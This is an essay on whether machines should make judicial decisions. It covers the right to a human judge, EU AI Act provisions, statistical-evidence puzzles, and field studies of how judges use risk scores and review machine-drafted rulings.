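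He is particularly wary of appeals to dignity because the word has many meanings. A 2011 survey found five in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He also argues that machines may sometimes protect dignity better. In a busy court, a powerful stranger may review a person's failings in public and rank him in a few minutes, perhaps while taking a dislike to him. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to than a person because they did not feel judged. Welfare claimants, whom others often look down on, might feel the same relief.

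Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to use sound training data and meet common standards of performance. Huq leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for further work. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese supports this approach in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and thinks people may one day demand machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. That is encouraging for small consumer claims, but eBay's customers chose to use the site and can leave, while a criminal defendant cannot choose another court. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed in all its purposes, from accuracy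 to dignity, and would rather protect human agency in ways that don't rely only on a human in the loop.

Huq's conclusion is limited to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which past data allow good predictions. He excludes many matters that courts now resolve through civil and criminal trials, so someone could accept all his arguments and still want a human to decide who gets custody of a child. He says a machine could make the predictions used in sentencing. But how much punishment a burglar deserves is not a prediction, so on his own account much of the sentencing decision should stay with a human.

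The faults of human judges are a separate reason for doubt. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them, because they think it overlooks special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. This seems right as a warning against comparing error rates alone, but a judge's faults do weaken some of the arguments for keeping her. If she issues two lines of standard reasons and never shows mercy, she provides neither the explanation nor the mercy that two of those arguments rely on. However, she is still subject to the law and holds public office, so the arguments from role-reversibility and authority remain largely intact.

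Vos concedes that some people may prefer a machine to decide end-of-life cases as well as child custody. He adds that the right answer may matter less in such cases than whether society accepts the outcome and empathises with it. A preference can remove an ethical objection if it comes from everyone with a serious stake in the decision. Two traders who both want a quick answer from a machine can give up their claim to a human judge. Two parents can also agree to this, but the six-year-old whose home they are arguing about has not. In an end-of-life case, the patient may be unconscious and unable to consent, and the relatives' understandable wish to take the emotion out of the decision cannot replace that consent.

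### What the law requires now

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the states that have joined the Convention. It guarantees a fair and public hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in civil disputes and criminal cases, but does not specify that the tribunal must be human. Vos argues that a machine probably does not qualify, though he can see both sides, and his Durham speech cites no court ruling on the point.

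Vos first argues that a machine's training dictates its responses, so it can only imitate independence. He concedes that upbringing and education shape humans too, so he relies more on machines' lack of emotion and empathy. That is an odd reason to deny that a machine is impartial, since a judge who felt nothing for either side might be more impartial than most. A better argument is that replacing many judges with one program could threaten judicial independence. A minister who wanted longer sentences would have to persuade or replace hundreds of judges, but someone who controlled a single sentencing program could lengthen every sentence overnight. That danger depends on who controls the program, so a legislature might be able to reduce it by putting the program under the courts' protection.

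Vos suggests that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, states might breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs a judge's decision. This does not seem to follow, because a law clerk is not a tribunal either, yet a judge who reads the clerk's memorandum and then makes up her own mind is still the one deciding. The difficulty arises when she stops making up her own mind, and Article 6 contains no test for when that has happened.

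The clearest official statement in favour of human judges is a July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly (A/80/169) by Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Her recommendations do not bind states, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds those that have joined it. Article 14 of the Covenant guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the committee that monitors the Covenant regards this right as absolute. She considers that it requires access to a human judge, and she recommends that states uphold a right to one.

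If she is right, the size of a claim makes no difference, because an absolute right has no exceptions for small sums. She accepts this and points out that people who bring small claims may depend heavily on the money. However, a machine's first ruling with a full appeal to a judge might count as "access", the word she uses. She also suggests reducing delay by automating decisions under a human judge's supervision in high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints.

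The judges whom Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but for different reasons. Some had in mind the sensitivity that family cases need, while others thought that only a human verdict could respect a criminal defendant's dignity. She also quotes the Supreme Court of Pakistan, which observed in 2025 that people see justice as legitimate because they believe another human being has listened to them, understood them and followed his or her conscience. This is a claim about what people believe, so it could become false if their beliefs changed. Shany (2023) identifies broad political support, moral claims and an analysis of the problem as among the usual justifications for recognizing new human rights. He is mainly describing how rights have won acceptance, so a right to a human judge could have wide support without being well founded.

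Besides the limits on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, European Union law has more detailed rules in the AI Act (2024). The Act's high-risk category covers systems that help a judicial authority apply the law to the facts, research tools, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. High-risk systems are subject to legal duties but are not banned. Because the Act refers to systems that "assist" a judicial authority, a machine that replaced the judge might fall outside the category on a literal reading. Vos thinks it would be surprising if the category did not also cover the decisions themselves.

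The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) contains the best-known sentence about courts: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty on its own. The sentence is therefore strong evidence of what the legislators wanted, but weaker evidence that EU law forbids a machine to give final judgment.

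The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence the outcome. Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives narrow procedural tasks as one example. The European Commission's guidance describes a system that searches earlier decisions for similar cases and then suggests wording for the final ruling. Such a system is high-risk because the test is the combined effect of its parts on the outcome. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by describing each part as harmless on its own.

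Recital 61 also excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. That category may be hard to apply to software that assigns cases to judges, because allocation may look like office work but determines which judge the parties get. Satterthwaite describes a dispute about Poland's random allocation system, which in a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling on the system, whose source code the authorities have not published.

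The duties for high-risk court systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

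## Why accuracy alone does not justify automation

The argument against choosing a decision-maker by accuracy alone has four steps:

1. A judicial decision must be accurate, fair, correctable and ethically acceptable.
2. A system can be accurate and still fail one or more of the other requirements.
3. Greater accuracy cannot make up for every such failure.
4. A system's accuracy alone therefore does not justify letting it make judicial decisions.

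The second premise is secure, since an accurate system can still spread its errors unfairly or leave them uncorrected. The other two premises are disputable. Fairness and correctability may matter only because they help courts reach right answers, in which case a sufficiently accurate machine would make them redundant. Or they may matter in themselves, but enough accuracy may always outweigh them.

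The four steps are compatible with the view that courts always have a reason to favour accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh it. The Toronto law professor Vincent Chiao (2023) defends this view, which he calls the Anodyne Thought, in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*. Rejecting it, he says, would mean giving some other value strong or even absolute priority over accuracy, which is contentious. The four steps don't require such a priority. A court whose judges are right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points of accuracy by automating, so a bad enough failure in another respect can outweigh the whole gain even if every value can be outweighed.

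### An oracle that gives no reasons

Suppose a court acquires an oracle that is always right about the facts and the law. It receives the papers in the plumber's claim and prints only "£600". An appeal would have no errors to correct, and no group would suffer more errors than another. If the other requirements were only ways of reaching right answers, the plumber and the customer could not reasonably want anything more.

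In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) would in principle welcome AI judges, but he expects that they would need to explain their rulings. A machine has no personal reputation for integrity, so only its written justifications could persuade people to accept its decisions. This is a good reason to doubt a new system that rules without giving reasons, but the doubt should fade if its rulings in 10,000 cases had agreed with evidence that emerged later.

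Neither the plumber nor other plumbers would learn whether he should also have fitted a different part or come back sooner. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws, a state language model called Judge.AI applies them, and people can ask the model for an advisory opinion before they act. This might partly solve the problem, because a plumber could check a planned repair in advance. But if the model gave no reasons, he would have to ask again about every variation, and legislators could not tell which of their rules was producing results they disliked. For Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a figure of £600 without a rationale would not be a valid judgment.

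These losses show that people can want more from a court than accuracy, but they do not show that a court should refuse the oracle. An innocent man charged with murder, in a country whose courts convict one innocent defendant in ten, would surely choose it, and it would be hard to justify to him a 10% risk of life in prison for the sake of an explanation. Perfect accuracy may well make up for the lack of reasons in his case. Reasons become more valuable as accuracy falls, because a machine that is right 95% of the time gets 50 cases in every 1,000 wrong, and those errors are much harder to find without reasons.

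### The gatecrasher case

L. J. Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a hypothetical case that raises the same question without a machine. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether spectator A paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission. A civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that A did not pay. Cohen nevertheless thinks it would be manifestly unjust for A to lose. If the organisers can win against A, they can win against every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people have already paid.

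Suppose the organisers of an event sue all 1,000 spectators for the entry fee, when 499 paid and 501 did not, and no evidence shows who paid. Holding every spectator liable produces 501 correct verdicts, while dismissing every claim produces 499. A court that cared only about accuracy would therefore make 499 people pay twice to gain two correct verdicts.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses an accident involving a bus. If an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, courts will accept that testimony. They typically will not hold the company liable merely because it owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is the same in both cases, so either the courts are confused or they care about something besides accuracy.

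Cohen's explanation is that ordinary probability forces the two sides to divide a fixed total. If the organisers' case is worth 50.1%, A's must be worth 49.9%. He would rather compare the strength of each side's case, and the organisers have presented nothing about A in particular. His explanation also applies to machines, because an output of "60% likely" could come from a thick file of conflicting testimony or from an almost empty one, and a court would need to know which.

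In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) explain that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson required evidence to have a suitable causal connection with what the defendant did. A photograph of A on the fence has such a connection, but Chiao points out that statistics often have one too. If A had paid, the organisers would have counted 500 payments instead of 499.

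Enoch and colleagues base their account on lottery tickets. Someone who holds a one-in-a-million ticket and has not seen the result does not know that she has lost. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves her with the same one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The newspaper reader would probably have believed something different if she had won, and Enoch and colleagues call such a belief sensitive. A finding against a spectator that rests on a headcount is usually insensitive, because the court would have reached it even if he had paid. (Cohen's exact figures are an odd exception, since one more payment would make the odds even. If only 300 people had paid, one more payment would make no difference to the verdict.)

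Sensitivity can distinguish good machine verdicts from bad ones, but it is not a difference between machines and human judges. A program that blames the plumber because most repairs to old boilers fail is not sensitive, since it would blame him however well he had worked. A program that blames him because of the customer's photograph of the leak may be sensitive, and testers can check whether its verdict changes when they substitute a photograph of a dry floor. A human judge who relied on the general failure rate would make the same mistake as the first program.

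Schmidt and colleagues prefer the philosopher Martin Smith's account, which depends on whether an error would need explaining. If A turned out to have paid, nobody would be puzzled, because 499 people did. But if a video showed him climbing the fence and he had paid, someone would want to know what had gone wrong. Schmidt and colleagues argue that software for comparing DNA can sometimes meet this standard, but that predictions of reoffending such as those from COMPAS are problematic. A language model's verdict is harder to classify, because when the model misjudges a case, often nobody can tell whether there is a fault to find or the case is simply one of the 5% it gets wrong.

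Enoch and colleagues developed the sensitivity account, but they do not think courts should care about such questions of knowledge for their own sake. They distrust statistics for the practical reason that relying on them can weaken the incentive to obey the law. If A will owe the money whether or not he pays at the gate, he has less reason to pay. A machine that decides cases by age or address weakens the incentive in the same way, because obeying the law changes neither. Chiao replies that the effect on behaviour probably varies a great deal, because many people know little about how courts use evidence and also obey the law for moral reasons.

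Chiao would judge a method of proof by its results across many cases. He discusses a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can identify the innocent one. Convicting all 100 punishes one innocent man, while acquitting all 100 frees 99 attackers, and which is worse depends on the harm each error does. He also denies that a wrongful conviction wrongs an innocent prisoner less when it rests on a mistaken eyewitness instead of a reliable statistic. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks statistics can never justify a verdict. But Chiao treats the choice as one between kinds of error, and the innocent man may also complain that the court made no attempt to distinguish him from the other 99.

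Refusing to rely on statistics can be unjust. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that courts should sometimes hold defendants liable on statistical evidence alone, drawing on negligence litigation against drug companies and other industries. Suppose several firms carelessly sold the same harmful drug, and a patient cannot show whose pills she took. Dismissing her claim protects firms that may not have harmed her, but it leaves her with nothing even though one of them did.

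A different criticism of Cohen's rodeo example is that it is unlike real litigation. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) argues that the legal system does not start with a defendant and then try to find out whether he committed some vaguely described act. That may be true of courts today, but Australia's Robodebt scheme started with a database of people and inferred debts from their average incomes. Automation makes it cheap to pursue everyone in a group, so Cohen's example could become more realistic.

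### Posner's cost theory

Richard Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973) offers a theory that needs no separate requirement of fairness. On his view, the purpose of legal procedure is to minimise the sum of error costs, which are the harm to society when courts get cases wrong, and direct costs, which include the time of judges, lawyers and litigants. It would therefore be wasteful to spend an extra dollar on procedure to prevent 99 cents' worth of error.

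One of Posner's examples is whether someone who faces deportation or the loss of a licence should get a hearing like a trial. He complains that lawyers tend to answer from a "purely visceral sense of fairness" or from a formal distinction between penalties and other sanctions. He would instead multiply the probability of an error by its cost. Suppose that a hearing reduces the chance of wrongly revoking a licence from 15% to 5%, and that a wrongful revocation costs £50,000. The hearing then saves £5,000 on average and is worth holding if it costs £1,000. For a £60 fine, the same improvement in accuracy would save only £6.

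Posner's theory does not justify automation by accuracy alone either, because a very accurate process could cost too much. But it does conflict with the claim that accuracy cannot make up for some failures. The theory requires that people can, in principle, price the consequences of misapplying the law, and if everything has a price, a large enough saving can outweigh any failure.

A total of the harm from errors does not show who suffers it. A hundred wrongful licence revocations produce the same total whether they affect drivers in general or only immigrants. People can also have complaints about correct decisions. If an agency rightly revokes a woman's licence but refuses to hear her, it has made no error for Posner to count. He could include the insult in the total, but someone would have to decide how bad it was, which is again a question about fairness. Posner admits that courts exclude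 reliable evidence when the police obtained it illegally, and he calls that rule exceptional. But lawyer-client confidentiality also keeps out evidence that would help courts find the truth.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, gives accuracy higher priority. He argues that American civil procedure has almost always put accuracy first, and has sacrificed it only when a slight gain would be disproportionately expensive. If someone showed that machines were more accurate than judges, the case for them might no longer depend on a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

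Hasday's first example is the robot umpire, a radar system that calls balls and strikes in minor league baseball. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even opponents of the machine concede that it is more accurate. Yet what counts as accurate is not entirely clear even in baseball. When a pitch only just clips certain edges of the strike zone, the written rule arguably makes it a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. The example is also of little use for assessing the other requirements, because an umpire does not hear evidence from the batter or explain each call to him, while an evicted tenant can reasonably expect a court to do both.

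### Volokh's test of written opinions

Volokh would judge a machine by the opinions it writes and disregard how it produces them. In his Modified John Henry Test, a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

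Volokh would let a program make rulings itself if judges almost never needed to change its drafts. He calls this a promotion, like that of a junior lawyer whose firm checks her drafts one by one until it trusts her enough to make her a partner. He accepts that letting a program rule would probably require constitutional amendments in the United States.

The test has two advantages. It can work without an agreed list of right answers, because a panellist persuaded by an opinion believes its result is correct. It also requires reasons, so the silent oracle would fail it.

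But a persuasive opinion can leave out an inconvenient fact. Volokh therefore proposes a separate test of fact-finding, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth. Rare faults are harder to detect. If a program mishandles one case in 200, a ten-case test has only about a 5% chance of including such a case. Persuasiveness is also a doubtful guide if, as Vos reported, machines can produce equally good arguments for opposite results. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation, but he also imagines a program that drafts an opinion for every plausible result and chooses the one it rates most persuasive. With such a program, the boiler customer might have to pay £900 instead of £600 only because the argument for £900 was slightly better written.

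The panel also sees very little of the process. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass borrows an idea from computer science, that whether two systems behave the same way depends on who is observing them. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard cannot tell whether someone washed it by hand or in a machine, but the parent who washed it can. Like the child, Volokh's panel sees only the result. It can compare the opinions, but it cannot see whether the customer had a chance to speak, how long she waited or whether she could afford to appeal.

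Blass gives an example of what such a comparison can miss. A 1984 reform of US federal sentencing was meant to reduce disparities between judges, but it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals instead of going to trial and risking a sentence under the new guidelines. A panel that read only sentencing opinions would have been unlikely to notice this. Volokh could reply that a court's output includes how it treats the parties. Including this would improve his test, but the test would then have to measure fairness and correctability directly.

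### Slow and fallible human courts

Defenders of automation often object that human courts do not meet these requirements either. Volokh compares judges with drivers. A self-driving car only has to match ordinary drivers to be useful, and they do not set a very high standard. Chiao warns that people apply a double standard when they reject machines for being biased or opaque, since judges are often both. The car accident experiment, in which GPT-5 outscored federal judges, makes the objection more appealing.

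The objection is right that machines should be compared with real courts, not ideal ones. But real courts also have protections against judges' faults, including reasons, hearings and appeals. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error. A machine that lacks these protections is therefore not justified merely because it is less faulty than an unsupervised judge. These protections should count in a court's favor only if the court provides them in practice. A tenant has little to lose from automation if a judge would otherwise decide the case in three minutes without explanation.

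Delay strengthens the objection. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims, but 300 give up because the wait for a judge is so long. If judges decide 90% of the remaining 700 claims correctly, 630 people get what they are owed. A machine that decides all 1,000 claims within a day and gets only 85% right gives 850 people what they are owed, which is 220 more than the judges do, even though the machine is less accurate.

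This is a powerful argument for automating some decisions, but it relies on speed and access, and would succeed even if the machine were less accurate than a judge. It therefore does not support the claim that accuracy is enough. It also does not show that the machine must make the decision, because a government could hire more judges or have a program prepare the files so that existing judges can decide more quickly.

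### Public choice and consent

In Policy Options, Tarantino argues that the choice of whether to automate judicial decisions belongs largely to the public, not only to judges and lawyers. Courts depend on public confidence, and they exist to deliver justice, not to give lawyers jobs. If AI can deliver justice faster and more cheaply without reducing that confidence, he thinks governments should explore it.

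He is right that the legal profession should not have a veto. But he combines the parties, whose satisfaction he would measure, with the wider public, whom he would consult, and the two groups may disagree. Homeowners who will never face eviction might be happy with a fast, cheap eviction program that tenants hate. A vote can give a machine legal authority, but a tenant who loses would still need to know why and be able to afford an appeal. Automation should therefore require public approval in addition to meeting the other requirements.

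Consent by the parties is a better justification, because they are the people who have something to lose. Volokh expects businesses to accept AI arbitration long before the public is willing to impose AI judges on criminal defendants. He suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree in advance on a set of test cases and the range of acceptable results. Two companies that chose a machine after studying its performance on such tests could reasonably give up a hearing, reasons and an appeal, so these requirements are partly rights that people can waive.

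A waiver justifies less when the person giving it was poorly informed or had no good alternative. Someone who accepts the terms of a phone contract has probably not compared arbitrators. A plumber who can have a machine's ruling today or a judge's in two years may choose the machine only because the court is slow. The parties also cannot consent on behalf of other people who would have learned from a published ruling. Valid consent does not require an accurate procedure, since two traders are free to settle their dispute by tossing a coin.

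### Weighted sums and minimums

People can agree on the requirements and on how well each option meets them, but still disagree about whether to automate because they combine the scores differently. The table compares a machine with a human process, using invented scores from 0 to 1. It leaves out ethicality, which is harder to score.

| | Machine | Human process |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 |
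| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Correctability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Average with 70% weight on accuracy, 15% on each of the others | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Minimum of 0.5 on each | Fails | Passes |

If fairness and correctability share the remaining weight equally, the machine scores higher overall whenever accuracy has more than about 57% of the weight. A court cannot tell from the scores whether that is too much weight for accuracy. An official who already wants the machine could see the scores and then pick a weight that favours it, so a court should choose its method before it sees the scores.

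A weighted sum can also count the same thing twice. If the scores are taken literally, the machine gets 5% of cases wrong and a fifth of those errors are corrected, which leaves 4% wrong. The human process gets 20% wrong and four-fifths of those errors are corrected, which also leaves 4%. The human process's higher score under equal weights is therefore justified only if correctability has some value beyond reducing final errors, perhaps because challenges expose faults that would affect later cases, or because people have a right to challenge decisions against them.

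Minimum scores are easiest to defend when a failure does grave or irreversible harm to a few people. A weighted sum lets the benefit to the many litigants who get correct rulings offset the harm to the few who get wrong rulings they cannot undo. A wrongly evicted tenant gains nothing from 95 correct rulings in other cases. Another reason to set a minimum for correctability is that successful challenges are one of the main ways a court learns that a system is less accurate than it seemed. If few people can challenge the machine's rulings, its accuracy score of 0.95 may be unreliable.

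The minimum should be set below perfection. Chiao points out that if avoiding false convictions had absolute priority, a fallible legal system could never convict anyone. A threshold of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, since a system that scores 0.49 is hardly worse than one that scores 0.51. If the human process also falls below the minimum, the rule excludes both options, but someone still has to decide the cases. The court must then improve one of them or accept the less bad one for now. A much lower minimum may be enough for a £60 fine, or for a dispute where both sides have knowingly agreed to use a machine.

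Minimums also give an operator a reason to fix a system's worst fault instead of arguing about weights. If clearer letters and a free review raised the machine's correctability from 0.20 to 0.50, the machine would pass. Its equally weighted average would be 0.78, slightly above the human process's 0.77.

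## Human review and the risk of a scapegoat

A court can try to make up for a machine's weaknesses by having a judge check and sign each ruling the machine proposes. This seems to combine the machine's speed with a judge's authority, mercy and ability to answer for the result, provided she actually checks. If she signs without checking, little changes except who takes the blame for mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms. In the plumber's claim, a judge would make an error of omission if she overlooked the photograph of the leak because the machine's draft did not mention it. She would make an error of commission if she had the photograph in front of her and still signed a draft that it contradicted. Cofone (2021), in *AI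 in Judicial Decision-Making*, contrasts automation bias with algorithmic aversion, the tendency to rely on a machine too little after seeing it make a mistake.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to the failure protects the system and its builders from blame.

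The person who controls a ruling can be different from the person who is legally responsible or blamed for it. A judge controls a ruling if she could in practice have changed it, which takes time and information as well as formal power. She is legally responsible if the law treats the ruling as hers, and she is blamed if other people hold it against her afterwards. A judge who signs hundreds of drafts a day is legally responsible for all of them but has very little control over them. She becomes a scapegoat if people blame her for more than she could control while someone with more control escapes blame.

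### What judges do with risk scores

Field studies in three American states suggest that judges often do not follow the risk scores they receive. If judges were strongly prone to automation bias, they would mostly follow the scores.

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with scores just above and below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. These defendants were nearly alike, so any jump in sentences at the cut-off probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people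 recommended for an alternative received one.

Overall, incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety and suggested that judges had aims of their own.

One of those aims was leniency towards the young. The tool gave defendants under 23 high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It rose by 4 points. A judge may reasonably depart from the tool's recommendation because they think a 19-year-old is less culpable than a 40-year-old, though someone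 who cares only about preventing crime could call those departures errors.

Kentucky judges had access to risk scores before the state recommended how to use them. From June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which meant a score below 14 on a scale of 0 to 24, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. It compared how bail decisions changed on each side of the cut-off, then accounted for judges who had previously ignored the scores. The recommendation alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing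 new from their low scores.

Albright's explanation is that if a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed a recommendation can pass some of the blame to whoever designed it. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average, possibly because a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. In these cases the tools may have protected judges from blame, which is the reverse of Elish's worry that humans shield a machine's makers.

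Even with that protection, Kentucky's judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the state's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, while following the tool would have raised it by 37.

The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In every case, software recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The table uses the paper's published counts to show how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

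| Recommendation | Match when the judge had not seen it | Match when the judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation three-quarters of the time when the judge saw it, as the last column shows, and 70% of the time when the judge did not. Most of that agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and a court that looked only at the last column could overestimate how often the judge followed the machine. When the judge saw a recommendation of cash bail, the defendant still got a signature bond almost half the time.

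Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge still did better than the tool would have alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject. The judge's general leniency may explain much of the advantage, since only 18% of defendants missed court and 25% were accused of a new crime.

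The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. Among people with the second-highest of six scores for new crime, showing the score reduced signature bonds from 58% to 45%. Yet new crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores predicted risk poorly and that bail did little to deter misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect tool could have achieved little, and the trial is weaker evidence about human review than its null result suggests.

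An average can also hide differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, among the 62 judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely than the others to release people charged with violence against an adult.

### Accepting too much and overriding badly

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool, which interviewees called "useless" and "a waste of time". *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

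Reviewers can fail by overriding the machine too often, as well as by passively accepting what it recommends. Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all leaves ten errors. A second reviewer, who rejects 20 at random, will on average correct two errors and introduce 18, leaving 26. A third, who rejects eight of the wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, leaves six. A court that measured only how often reviewers disagreed with the machine would consider the second the most conscientious.

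Some official guidance comes close to this mistake. Green describes documents warning that regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. But a reviewer who rarely disagrees with an excellent system may be doing her job. Review should be judged by how many errors remain afterward, and the right fix depends on what is causing them. A reviewer who accepts everything may need fewer cases, while one who rejects the wrong recommendations needs to learn how her past decisions turned out. If every judge ignores a tool, the problem may be with the tool.

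Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges, and that the declining use of scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. That is fair for risk scores, which are only one number a judge considers while deciding a case. But a language model can draft the whole judgment, including the reasons. A judge who rejects that draft has to write another, while rejecting a score takes no extra work. The field studies therefore offer little reassurance about courts where judges mainly sign drafts written by a model.

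### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose a court sends one judge 200 machine-written draft rulings in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If 3% of the drafts are wrong, six need correcting. If she catches a third of those, the court issues four wrong rulings under her name each day, or 880 over 220 working days.

The reviewer may be perfectly diligent, but she has only 2.4 minutes per draft, which is barely enough to read it, let alone the evidence. A wrong draft reaches her about once every 80 minutes, after about 32 good ones. Formally, she has complete control because she can reject any draft.

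Giving each draft 12 minutes would take five judges. One judge could instead read 40 drafts properly and leave the other 160 unread. If careful reading catches 90% of errors and she chooses the 40 at random, she will find only about one of the six, fewer than before. If the court can identify a group of 40 that contains half the errors, she will find nearly three. Either way, the court could no longer claim that a judge decided every case, as it can when she signs all 200. The parties in the other 160 cases would know that no judge had considered them, and the court would have to offer those parties a proper appeal.

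### Green's objection to review policies

Green disputes that claim. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight any of these approaches depends on, and that requiring it therefore makes flawed systems look safe.

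He supports the first step with evidence that people both follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. Governments also ask staff to notice an algorithm's errors, even though they adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than those staff.

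The second step is political. An agency that would not dare let a dubious algorithm decide alone can adopt it by adding a reviewer. It can then praise the algorithm's precision when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. Austria's employment service promoted its system for assessing job seekers by calling the system objective and precise. When critics objected, the service said it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. A reviewer also cannot fix a fault in a system's purpose. Checking each Robodebt letter for arithmetic errors would not have stopped the unlawful averaging.

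Green thinks the Wisconsin Supreme Court made this mistake when it upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the COMPAS score had not changed it. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

The second half of Green's argument is stronger than the first. A score could properly tip a close decision about supervision without determining it, as an employer's reference might, so the court's position is not quite as contradictory as Green claims. But a judge needs to know how reliable a score is before giving it any weight, and the secrecy of COMPAS made that very difficult.

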